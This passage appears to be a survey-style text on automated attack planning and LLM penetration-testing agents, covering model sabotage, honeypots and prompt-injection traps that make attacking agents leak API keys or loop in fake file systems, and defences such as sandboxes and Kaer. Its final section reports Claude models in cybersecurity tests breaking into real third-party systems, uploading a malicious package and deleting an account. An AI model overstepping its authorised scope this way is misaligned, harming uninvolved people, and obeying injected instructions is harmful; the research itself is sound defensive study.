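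The first rule covers the case where the ball has to be in two places, and the second covers the case where the ball disappears. Fišer proves that neither rule removes a plan. *Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups for Classical Planning* (2018), an earlier paper by Fišer and Komenda, reported that finding dead-end actions in this way could substantially increase the number of tasks solved.

On 1,247 unaltered competition problems, Fišer's improved method removed 7.7% of the ground actions on average. It removed 46% in Barman and 23% in Floortile, mostly or entirely by the dead-end rule, so ordinary models also contain many such actions. But LAMA didn't solve a significantly different number of problems with the improved method than with the standard one, so a smaller task isn't always easier. Fišer didn't test the models that Vallati and Chrpa had edited, so it is unknown how much of their slowdown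 the method would undo. LAMA's preprocessing already found some sets of this kind, yet LAMA was among the planners that kept the impossible Gripper action.

The method is less promising for attack planning. In Core Security's model, a hop adds the fact "controls D" and removes nothing, so that fact can't belong to a useful set $M$, and the dead-end rule would miss an added action that crashes the database. Security domains were also among the slowest to analyse. The search for sets took under a millisecond in 1,490 of 1,957 problems, but the 49 that took more than a second all came from Caldera, the Cyber Security domain and a spreadsheet domain. Planning researchers still use the method. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (2026), for example, uses it in a planner that grounds only part of a task.

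Vallati and Chrpa also call for better tools for checking models. A 2016 competition for planning engineers had shown that such tools were scarce. The need has probably grown since LLMs began to write attack models, as in AURORA and *CVE2AP*, because people may not have read every line. For a model like Core Security's, even a simple tool could list hosts without facts, actions with unusually many variables, and any action that makes a fact false.

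## Can removing a few actions ruin a plan or hide an attack?

The edits in Vallati and Chrpa's experiments slowed planners down without ruling out any plan. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who wants to ruin the plan itself and can do so only by removing ground actions.

Let $O$ be the set of ground actions in a task, and let $C(O)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan, with $C(O) = \infty$ if there is no plan. The adversary may remove up to $k$ actions and looks for the set $X$ that gives

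$$\max_{X \subseteq O,\; |X| \le k} C(O \setminus X)$$

In the experiments, $k$ is never more than ten, while $O$ often contains thousands of actions.

In the small network, the ground actions are the four hops. Removing the hop from the internet (I) to the web server (W) leaves no plan. If that hop has to stay because customers use the web server, removing both the hop from W to the workstation (A) and the hop from W to the database (D) also leaves no plan.

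### What the adversary knows

In an offline attack, the adversary removes the actions before planning starts. In an online attack, the adversary removes them while the victim is carrying out the plan, and the victim has to plan again from its current position. In both cases, the adversary knows the goal and the victim's starting point or current position. A better-informed adversary also knows the heuristic that guides the victim's planner and, in an online attack, may know the victim's next move. A "black-box" adversary knows neither the heuristic nor the next move.

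### Why not just try everything?

One approach treats every state as a point and draws an arrow wherever an action leads from one state to another. A minimum cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates the start from the goal, and fast algorithms can find one. But the number of states can double with every fact, so the graph is usually far too large. The smallest cut may also need more than $k$ removals. It also counts arrows rather than actions, and a single action can account for many arrows. For example, the hop from W to D leads from {I, W} to {I, W, D} and from {I, W, A} to {I, W, A, D}.

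The adversary can use brute force instead of the graph. They find a plan, remove each of its actions in turn, replan each time, and keep the most harmful removal. For a plan with $p$ actions, this takes $p + 1$ runs of the planner. In the small network, the adversary needs four runs to find that removing the hop from I to W does the most harm.

For two removals, Vie and colleagues describe trying every pair of actions in the original plan, but this can miss the best pair. If the hop from I to W has to stay, the only pair to try is W to A and A to D, and removing both still leaves the direct route at a cost of 50. The best pair includes the hop from W to D, which wasn't in the original plan, so a reliable search has to choose the second removal from the new plan found after the first removal.

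The number of runs grows roughly as $p^k$. The first plan in Bob's office had 28 steps, so three removals would take about 1 + 28 + 28² + 28³ = 22,765 runs if the later plans were equally long. At two seconds per run, they would take less than 13 hours. Ten removals would take about 3 × 10^14 runs. Brute force is therefore impractical for large tasks or many removals, but an adversary with a small attack model could run it overnight.

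### The window heuristic

Vie and colleagues developed a faster method that reuses what the adversary learns from small tasks. The adversary first builds a table of harmful patterns:

1. Generate small random tasks from the same domain and solve them.
2. In each one, use brute force to find the most harmful action to remove.
3. Save a "window" around it, consisting of four successive states and the three actions between them. The harmful action comes last.
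4. Delete the facts that don't change within the window, and merge windows that differ only in the names of their objects.
5. Keep the windows that turned up most often.

For a large task, the adversary runs their own simple planner and compares the states it explores with the table. When a window matches, the adversary removes the window's last action, and continues until the planner finishes or the adversary has removed $k$ actions. In a cargo domain, for example, one window has a plane make two flights and then unload a package. If the plane can't unload it, the package never arrives.

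The method gives only a guess, because a removal that ruined a small task may do little harm in a large one with more alternatives. But the adversary needs to use brute force only on tasks small enough to solve quickly.

### Walls in a maze

The online experiments used D\* Lite, a route-finding program for robots that have to react to obstacles. The adversary added walls to a maze while the robot was moving through it. Here a window was a block of three by three squares, and the table came from 500 random mazes of 15 by 15 squares. An attack succeeded if the robot's route became longer or disappeared:

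| Adversary knew | Success, one wall | Success, two walls | Extra steps, one wall | Extra steps, two walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic and next move | 66.9% | 82.7% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Heuristic only | 57.5% | 79.7% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Neither | 60.4% | 82.8% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Inside knowledge hardly mattered. The robot can move in only four directions, so even a black-box adversary can often guess where it will go next. (Elsewhere in the paper, the black-box success rates are 56.5% and 79.0%, which doesn't change the picture.)

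In the abstract, Vie and colleagues describe adding one wall as removing a single action, but a wall blocks a whole square and so removes up to four moves into it. In a computer network, this is more like unplugging a machine than closing one connection. They also don't report how much harm a random wall on the robot's route would do, so it's hard to tell how much of the success is due to the table.

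### Competition tasks and Munich airport

The abstract is confusing about the second planner. It first names Fast Downward, then credits the results to "Fast Forward", which is a different program. According to the experimental section, the planner was Fast Downward, using a heuristic that came from Fast Forward. The adversary was a black-box one working offline with a much simpler planner. With up to four removals, the attack succeeded this often:

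| Domain | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Airport | 100% |
| Openstacks (scheduling orders) | 100% |
| Floortile | 95.0% |
| Barman | 85.7% |
| Hiking | 75.0% |
| Tetris | 70.6% |
| Data-network | 41.7% |

The text gives 58.3% for Data-network instead. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate.

According to the paper's introduction, removing three actions made 70% of tasks unsolvable in some domains, where the adversary had over 500 actions to choose from. The abstract seems to apply this result to a whole planning competition.

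The airport tasks came from a simulation of ground traffic at Munich airport, in which planes have to reach their gates or take off. Removing one action raised the cost of the plans by 4.7 on average, and removing two made every task unsolvable. Vie and colleagues removed the actions from the planner's input, so the experiment doesn't show how anyone would block those movements at a real airport.

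They found that tasks were harder to spoil if the goal consisted of independent parts, such as separate deliveries, because the planner only had to replace one part of the plan. This helps only if that part has an alternative, since the whole task is unsolvable if even one package can't be delivered.

Some removals backfired. With six removals in Data-network, the average plan cost fell by 7 units. Fast Downward was searching for a good plan rather than the best one, and the missing actions led it to a better part of the search space. This can't happen with an optimal planner, because every plan that remains after a removal was already available before.

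### What the hardness result means

Vie and colleagues prove that choosing the best $k$ actions to remove is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly on every input could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly, and nobody knows such a method. To prove this, they turn any road map into a planning task with one fact for each place and one action for each road, so that closing a road is the same as removing an action. Choosing which $k$ roads to close to lengthen the shortest route the most was already known to be NP-hard, so choosing the actions must be at least as hard.

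This result offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on a planner, because it concerns finding the best possible choice on the hardest inputs, and an adversary only needs a choice that does enough harm.

For a model like Core Security's, in which every action is a hop, the adversary can compute the minimum cut on the map of machines instead of the graph of states. That map has only 480 points for the company's largest test network, and each arrow is one hop. Choosing $k$ removals to make the lowest-cost attack appear as costly as possible is still NP-hard, but it is easy to find the fewest removals that hide every attack, and a planner's failure to find any attack is the result that would help an intruder most.

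### Plans that survive lost actions

Vie and colleagues saw no easy defence. A planner that always chooses the optimal plan is predictable, but making it less predictable means accepting worse plans, which is what the adversary wanted. They suggested hiding the goal or preparing to recover from failures.

Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, offer a guarantee of recovery. A state is 0-resilient if the goal can still be reached from it. For larger $k$, a state is $k$-resilient if it already satisfies the goal, or if there is an action $a$ that meets two conditions:

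- If $a$ works, it leads to another $k$-resilient state.
- If $a$ fails, the state is still $(k-1)$-resilient without it.

In the small network, the attacker's initial state is only 0-resilient, since the hop from I to W has no alternative. Once the attacker controls W, the state is 1-resilient, because the attacker can still hop directly to D if the hop to A fails.

Resilient plans need spare routes or equipment, and ordinary tasks often have too little. On 106 competition tasks, Aineto and colleagues' program found plans that could survive one failure for 56 tasks, two failures for 12, and three failures for none. On 30 tasks designed with more spare equipment, it found plans that could survive three failures for 21 tasks. The program was worse at proving that no resilient plan exists. Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues have since improved this in *Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks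 and Regressed State Formulas*.

Resilience also limits what someone can hide. If the initial state of an attack model is $k$-resilient, deleting any $k$ ground actions still leaves an attack for the planner to find. Hiding every route into a network is harder when there are more of them, so a well-defended network with one remaining route is the easiest to misrepresent as secure.

### Hardening the network or corrupting the model

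A network's owner can use the same calculation for defence. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) study Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in Windows networks. The popular tool BloodHound finds the shortest route from an ordinary account to one with full control. In their model, as in Stackelberg planning, the defender moves first by blocking a limited number of connections, and the attacker then takes the shortest remaining route.

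If the attacker has only one possible starting point, this is the road-closing problem from Vie and colleagues' proof. Guo and colleagues made it manageable by using the structure of these networks, which tend to follow the company's organisation chart and have short attack routes. Their largest experiment had 5,997 accounts, computers and other items.

They also show why choosing one removal at a time is risky. In their example, three accounts lead to the same point, and two connections lead from there towards full control. A defender who picks the best single removal each time blocks two of the accounts and leaves the third with a route. Blocking the two connections instead stops all three.

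Hardening means removing a hop from the real network, for instance by repairing a flaw or adding a firewall rule. Deleting the same hop from the model alone changes only the planner's answer:

| Hops removed | Planner's answer | Intruder's cost after hardening | Intruder's cost if only the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| W to A | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| W to A and W to D | No attack | No attack | 30 |

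Let $R$ be the set of hops that work in the real network and $M$ the set in the model. The planner calculates $C(M)$, while a real intruder needs only $C(R)$. If the model starts out correct, the two are equal. An owner who removes $X$ from the network and updates the model changes both to $C(R \setminus X)$. A saboteur who deletes $X$ from the model changes the planner's answer to $C(R \setminus X)$, but the intruder still needs only $C(R)$. Both the owner and the saboteur choose $X$ to maximise $C(R \setminus X)$, so the best $X$ is the same for both if they can remove the same hops. A saboteur could therefore use a report of the company's most valuable repairs to choose which hops to delete from the model.

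Repairing A and adding the firewall rule takes three days, while a saboteur can delete two lines in seconds. The saboteur is limited mainly by the risk that someone will notice. A public web server that nobody can reach from the internet would look odd, but a workstation without a known flaw wouldn't.

Deleting one line can also remove more than one action. Both hops into the database require D to have flaw X, so deleting that fact from the problem model hides every attack. In Core Security's model, deleting one exploit from the domain model would remove it for every machine it works on. But a real machine may have several exploitable flaws, and removing one exploit has no effect if another makes the same hop.

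The number of changes needed depends on bottlenecks. When Pozanco and colleagues tested shielding, a single change made many of the standard planning tasks unsolvable, often because it removed a fact that every plan needed. In the small network, control of W is such a fact. The artificial graphs that Pozanco and colleagues tested had more independent routes, and all but the smallest group needed about 11 changes or more.

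The same gap between model and network can arise without a saboteur. Suppose an administrator marks the firewall rule as finished, but the firewall never receives it. If the company updates its model from the list of finished repairs instead of from a new scan, the hop from W to D disappears from the model but still works in the network.

### Finding the missing hop

A plan validator does not help here, just as it does not help against slowdown edits. Any plan that remains is still valid, so the company needs evidence from outside the model.

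The simplest check is a second source of data. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), programs that build attack graphs automatically usually rely on vulnerability scans alone. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) describes accurately mapping the connections between machines in a large organisation as an open problem, partly because of firewall rules and undocumented equipment settings. Records of network traffic could help. If W exchanged data with A yesterday but the model shows no connection between them, the discrepancy needs an explanation. The second source has to be independent of the first, since two scanners that use the same incomplete vulnerability database will miss the same flaws.

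Attacks that have already worked provide stronger evidence. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, use "positive plans" for plans that work in the real world but may not work in the model. Suppose last month's testers went from I to W, then to A and D. The company can replay these hops in the model without any search. If the replay stops because the hop from W to A is missing, the model is wrong unless someone has closed that connection or repaired A since the test.

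A replay can only reveal hops that someone has used, so at least some tests should begin without the model.

Correcting the model automatically is harder than finding the fault. Sheng and Bercher point out that even with a single positive plan, deciding whether a given number of changes to the actions is enough to make it work is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A program may also repair the wrong thing. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models suggest single changes to a domain model, such as removing a precondition. If the connection between W and A is missing from the problem model, removing the requirement that two machines be connected would make last month's attack work again in the model, but it would also let the attacker hop from the internet straight to the database.

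One version of that method guards against such mistakes by using examples that must fail. The company could include the direct hop from I to D, which its testers know is impossible, and the bad repair would then fail the check.

The company can also search for suspicious gaps without a record of an earlier attack. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026), a survey of methods that deliberately change planning tasks, describes work that explains why a task has no plan by finding changes to the initial state that would give it one. In the small network with both connections out of W missing, the attacker can reach I and W, while A and D lead to the target. Any connection from I or W to A or D would open a route, so the company tests these four connections on the real network and finds that two of them work.

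On a network of 480 machines split evenly in this way, a scanner would have 240 × 240 = 57,600 connections to test, which is a reasonable number. The test would still miss a route that depends on two missing facts, for example if someone had deleted both a connection and the flaw at its other end.

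## Can the network under test mislead an automated attacker?

CALDERA, CheckMate and the POMDP planners collect facts during the attack, so whoever controls the target machines also controls much of the planner's input.

A POMDP can allow for unreliable observations, because its function $O$ gives the probability of each one. But someone has to set those probabilities beforehand. If an owner changes how a machine answers, the real probabilities change, but the planner keeps using the old ones.

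### A host that lies

In the earlier scanning example, a host runs version 1 of a program with probability 0.6 and version 2 with probability 0.4. Each exploit costs 10 and a scan costs 2. Trying exploit 1 without a scan costs 14 on average. If the attacker scans and believes the answer, the average cost depends on the host's honesty:

| The host's answer | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always true | 2 + 10 = 12 |
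| Always "version 1" | 2 + 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 |
| Always the wrong version | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 |

An attacker who noticed that the answers were always wrong could reverse them and get back to 12. The constant answer does less damage, but the attacker can't recover any information from it, and it makes scanning worse than not scanning.

These figures are for an attacker that tries the other exploit after a failure. A tester that gives up after one failure misses the 40% of cases in which the host runs version 2. In those cases, it tells the owner that the host withstood the attack.

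A planner that assumes scans are never wrong has a different problem. After a scan reports "version 1", the planner's belief gives version 2 a probability of zero. If exploit 1 then fails, which is impossible under its model, the formula for updating the belief divides by zero. A sensible program would then treat the model as wrong.

A better model would include false answers. Suppose a share $q$ of hosts always answer "version 1" and the rest report their true version. Scanning then costs $12 + 4q$ on average, which is less than 14 as long as $q$ is below one half. Scans are therefore still useful when a few hosts give false answers, provided the planner keeps exploit 2 in reserve.

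### Honeypots for language models

Network owners have long given attackers false answers on purpose. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts, delays or observes attackers. Ordinary users have no reason to touch it, so any contact is suspicious. A honeytoken is decoy data, such as a fake password that sets off an alarm when someone uses it.

Decoys work against human attackers. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional testers in which those who merely heard that there might be decoys made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were fake.

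LLM agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) traces honeypots for LLM agents to late 2024. Reworr and Volkov used hidden instructions to make attacking agents reveal themselves, while a separate group used them to make agents sabotage their own attacks.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes the sabotage system, Mantis. It places vulnerable-looking decoys beside the real services and inserts its instruction only after an agent has broken into a decoy. By then the agent has shown hostile intent, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. The instruction either sends the agent into an endless fake file system or leads it to give the defender control of the attacker's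 machine.

Three agents, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three very easy practice machines, ten times in each configuration. The best agent succeeded in about 95% of runs without Mantis. When Mantis was active, the agents succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis worked as intended in about 95%. Agents in the endless file system never tried to leave, even when a single listing contained thousands of folders, which would have made a person suspicious.

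Mantis had little time to work on the easy machines, because agents broke into undefended ones after about six rounds on average. When Mantis failed, it was mostly because an agent couldn't get into the decoy and turned to the real service instead.

False information soon proved more dependable than hidden instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a tool that plants misleading text in places such as logs, file names and settings. Most of its 15 techniques need no prompt injection and rely on fake records, wrong version numbers and large numbers of useless leads. Adding an injected instruction helped a few techniques but generally reduced effectiveness, because the model often noticed the manipulation.

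A single planted item misled an agent that read it in 55% to 68% of cases on average, depending on the model. To test complete attacks, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, three times with ten planted items and three times with none. The agent never got into a defended machine, which they report as a 100% success rate for the defence. But it also never got into four of the machines when they were undefended, so only the other seven provide any evidence that the defence worked.

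### Decoys that respond to the agent

CHeaT plants its text before the attack and does not change it afterwards. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a decoy that adapts to the attacker. The decoy is a web address that ordinary visitors never reach but an automated search is likely to find. An LLM writes its replies, keeping them consistent with one another and with the real application. If the agent keeps probing, the replies become more promising and eventually include a claim that further access requires an API key.

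An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer to the company that runs a model, so anyone who has it can use the model at the customer's expense. An agent that falls for the trap searches its own machine for an API key and sends it to the defender.

The researchers tested eight published agents with two models each, and ran each combination three times, which makes 48 runs for each kind of defence. The real application had a flaw that the agents could exploit:

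| Defence | Real target captured | Agent's key captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (95.8%) | – |
| Fixed decoy | 44 (91.7%) | 0 |
| Key request after three interactions | 43 (89.6%) | 5 (10.4%) |
| AgentTrap | 38 (79.2%) | 9 (18.8%) |

Even with AgentTrap, the agents captured the real target in almost four out of five runs. All nine keys that were given up came from CAI and PentestAgent, which also account for six of the eight successes that AgentTrap prevented. These two agents gave up the key in all six runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in three of six with the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 18.8% therefore depends heavily on which agents were tested, and three runs per setting are too few to say much about any particular agent.

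AgentTrap leaves the real flaw exposed, so it protects the application only while the agent prefers the decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead moves the attacker away from the real application. Before any attack, its LLM agents read the application's code, plan decoys and mark risky places. When a visitor touches a decoy, uses a fake password or sends an obvious attack to a marked place, a router redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application containing fake secrets.

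One of the attackers in the test was ARTEX, the system that state-aligned hackers have used in real intrusions. The table gives the number of tasks in which the attacker compromised the real application:

| Attacker | Tasks | No defence | Decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of the defended runs in the second row were valid, so the zero is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. In about half of its runs against the decoys, ARTEX still had a working exploit, but it worked on the copy. The plan cost around $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes for each application. The defense is weakest before the router identifies an attacker, because the first requests go to the real application. An attacker who changes identity would also start again as a new visitor.

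Decoys may add little protection where the owner can repair the flaw. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small model access to a mock application that leaked a real key. The model stole the protected records in all 20 runs, but in none after Ghifiardi closed the leak or replaced it with a fake key. Unlike the repair, the fake key triggered an alarm, which let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs. In an earlier trial with decoys placed beside the leak, another small model ignored them all and went straight for the real key. Decoys seem useful mainly for detection when the owner knows about the flaw. Redirecting attackers to a copy is more valuable for flaws the owner hasn't yet found.

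### Recognising a decoy

Attackers can learn about decoys too. Cordeiro and colleagues built an attacking agent, Rouxii, in two versions that ran the same tools on the same networks. The prompt for one version also pointed out known signs of honeypots and explained how to interpret them. Across three open models, eleven network layouts and twelve rounds, the difference was very large:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about honeypots |
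|---|---|---|
| Honeypots identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Real services mistaken for honeypots | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The signs were present in the tools' output almost every time in both versions, but the models with the ordinary prompt didn't recognise the honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to "framing, not evidence". However, the honeypots were three well-known open-source programs, and the prompt described signs that researchers had already published. The experiment shows how easily an informed attacker can recognise a standard decoy. A decoy built from the owner's own application, like those of Roh and colleagues, wouldn't have the same signs.

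Recognition also has a cost when decoys are rare. In a network of 1,000 machines with 10 decoys, an agent with Rouxii's error rates would flag about 10 decoys and 7 genuine machines. If it skipped everything it flagged, about four in ten of the skipped machines would be real. (The 0.7% rests on a single mistake, so the true proportion could be quite different.)

False text on a genuine machine is harder to recognise than a fake machine. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a prompt that described their defences and told it to avoid them. The share of planted items that misled it fell from 84% to 1%, but it also rejected 94% of the harmless items. "Total skepticism leads to paralysis", they write. A majority vote among several detectors was more balanced. The agent rejected 25% of the harmless items, and each planted item misled it with a probability of about 14%. But an agent meets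 more than one trap, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.142)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

An agent can look for the technical quirks that a honeypot program repeats in every installation. But a false sentence in a log may have no such quirks, so an agent that distrusts it must also distrust many true sentences.

### Choosing targets on a budget

An agent doesn't have to be sure that a machine is fake to decide that others are more promising. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, treat this as a problem of spending a limited budget. Their agent gives each machine $i$ the score

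$$s_i = b_i V_i - (1 - b_i)P - \mu c_i$$

Here $b_i$ is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how genuine the machine looks, and $V_i$ is the severity of its flaw on a scale with a maximum of 1. $P$ is the penalty for entering a honeypot, which the researchers set at 0.438. $c_i$ is the amount the agent has already spent on the machine, and $\mu$ is the weight given to that amount. The agent attacks the machine with the highest positive score.

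Suppose one machine has a severe flaw (0.9) but looks doubtful (0.5), while another has a milder flaw (0.6) and looks genuine (0.8). Before the agent has spent anything, their scores are:

- 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.438 = 0.23 for the doubtful machine
- 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.438 = 0.39 for the genuine-looking one

The agent starts with the genuine-looking machine. With $\mu = 10$, the starting value in the experiments, spending two cents on that machine without success lowers its score to 0.19, and the doubtful machine becomes the better choice. The program adjusts $\mu$ as the money runs out, but with the published settings and a budget of $5, $\mu$ can change by only about 0.5, so it is almost constant.

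The test network had 12 genuine machines and 8 honeypots. The attacking agent ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and could break into at most four of the genuine machines. With a $5 budget, it captured an average of 3.66 of them over three runs, compared with 3.00 when the budget was split equally among the machines and 2.33 when targets were chosen at random. With a $1 budget, all three methods captured a third of a machine on average.

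Avoiding honeypots explains little of this advantage. At $5, the agent wasted $0.18 on them, compared with $0.23 for the equal split and $0.20 for random choice. Removing parts of the method shows more clearly what mattered:

| Version, with $5 | Genuine machines captured | Wasted on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| No check before connecting | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| No check after breaking in | 2.66 | $0.31 |
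| Past spending ignored | 0.33 | $0 |

Without the term for past spending, the agent got stuck early and never reached a honeypot. A rule that makes an agent leave an unproductive machine should also help against a trap like Mantis's endless file system, even if the agent doesn't recognise it.

The check before connecting identified half of the honeypots and rejected no genuine machines. The check after breaking in classified all 16 machines correctly in a separate test, but the set-up made this easy. The check asked each machine to contact an outside collector, and the researchers allowed this connection for genuine machines and blocked it for honeypots. A real database behind a strict firewall would also fail the check, so an agent that relied on it would abandon the kind of machine that an owner most wants to test.

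### When the attacker works for the owner

A decoy can mislead an authorised tester's agent as well as a criminal's. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes CHeaT's effects as false leads, a wasted budget and incorrect findings in the agent's report to its operator. The network's owner would welcome these effects on a criminal's agent, but the owner has paid for an authorised tester's report and may use it to decide what to repair.

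Some false findings would be easy to catch, because an owner who planted fake secrets could immediately recognise them in the report. In experiments by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys. In 20 of these, it had no working exploit, and in five it correctly reported another item as a decoy.

A missing finding is harder to catch. Some of CHeaT's techniques are meant to convince an agent that a machine has no flaws, or to hide important facts among useless ones. A tester deceived by them reports to the owner that there is no attack.

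Even a successful exploit proves less than it did in Core Security's system, where control of a machine was hard evidence of a vulnerability. An exploit that works on a copy is still evidence of a flaw in the software, since the real application runs the same code. But it doesn't show that an intruder could have reached the real data, because the router might have redirected the intruder too.

An owner can avoid these problems by telling the tester about the decoys or exempting the test from them, but the test then doesn't show how well the decoys work. The owner can't do this with traps that someone else has set. An intruder who already controls the web server in the small network could make it appear repaired, waste the tester's budget or ask for the agent's key.

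None of these studies tested an intruder's trap against an authorised test. But AgentTrap targeted published penetration testing tools, and *Say Shibboleth* cites work by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in which a malicious web server took over such an agent. In the *Say Shibboleth* experiments, Pasquini and colleagues also identified the model behind an attack with about 90% accuracy among 15 candidates, using text that the agents had to write to get past the decoys and any model names they gave. An intruder could use the same method to choose a trap that suits the model.

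Decoys can also catch a company's ordinary software agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. This was a single case with a small model, but it weakens the assumption that only attackers touch honeytokens.

### Protecting the agent

AgentTrap's results support two defences, one of which is using a model that recognises the trap. Three of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave up no key in 18 runs. According to Wang and colleagues, the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. A warning in the instructions was not enough to protect CAI, which tells its model to check replies for malicious content but still gave up the key in five of six runs.

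But a model that recognises one trap can still be misled by another. Opus 4.8, which had been instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, never gave AgentTrap a key, but the decoys and the copy kept it away from most of the applications it could otherwise have compromised.

The other defence is to keep the key where the agent can't get it. An agent called Strix used the same two DeepSeek models as CAI but leaked no key, because its attack tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the process that holds the key. This works even if the model treats everything the decoy sends as true. It doesn't protect the agent's findings, because false information, such as a wrong version number, can still enter the sandbox.

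A planner can also avoid reading the target's text at all. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, present a system for teams of LLM agents in which a planner assigns steps to the others and changes the plan when a step fails. In most such systems, the planner reads a free-text report on the failure, and a hostile report can contain instructions. Kaer handles a failure like this:

1. The agent chooses a reason from a fixed list. None of its other text reaches the planner.
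2. The planner repairs the rest of the plan, using only a fixed set of operations.
3. A program checks that the new plan follows the user's rules before anything runs.

At each step, a gateway blocks any tool that the step doesn't need. If the list has ten reasons, a hostile agent can send only ten different messages, whereas free text would let it send anything.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer with two OpenAI models on tasks that required replanning, some of them with a malicious agent in the team. For comparison, they used ControlValve, an earlier defence, and Magentic-One, which has none:

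| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked: Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| Attacks blocked: ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Attacks blocked: Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed: ControlValve | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Harmless tasks completed: Kaer | 64.3% | 65.7% |

Kaer is safer and more useful than ControlValve, but it left about a third of the harmless tasks unfinished. Mallick and colleagues attribute some of the loss to the fixed reasons, which give the planner only the kind of failure and not the details.

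That loss could be larger in a penetration test, where the next exploit may depend on a version number in an error message. A tester built like Kaer would need to pass on version numbers and similar facts in a fixed format, as CheckMate does. Nobody has yet tested Kaer on penetration testing.

A fixed format keeps out instructions but not false information. Kaer replans only when a step fails, and its basic version doesn't check whether the result of an apparently successful step is true. Adding an LLM that checks each result raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% in a further test. But the answer "version 1" has the right form and looks plausible, so it would probably pass this check too. The planner would detect a problem only when exploit 1 failed. It could then try exploit 2, at the average cost of 16.

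## What happened when AI testers were told that real systems were simulated?

False information can also come from the people who run the test. In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

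All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester has to break into a fictional target and find a secret string. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

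In a planning model, these would be two separate faults. The first is a false fact in the initial state, namely that only the exercise is reachable. This validly implies that any machine the tester can reach belongs to the exercise.

The second fault is that the goal has no limits. In the small network, the action `compromise` has three preconditions, none of which requires permission. If a misconfiguration connected the web server (W) to a stranger's machine that had flaw X, the planner would treat that machine as another stepping stone. The modeller could prevent this by adding a fourth precondition, `(in_scope ?t)`, and a matching fact for each of the company's three machines. PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so the planner would discard the hop to the stranger's machine before the search, even if the modeller was wrong about the internet connection.

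### The four incidents

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that concerns Anthropic most. It planned to reach its fictional target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to get a phone number and money before it found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

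In four runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the intended target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted an account.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then looked for the flag elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped after it recognised that the company was real.

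In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the test, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

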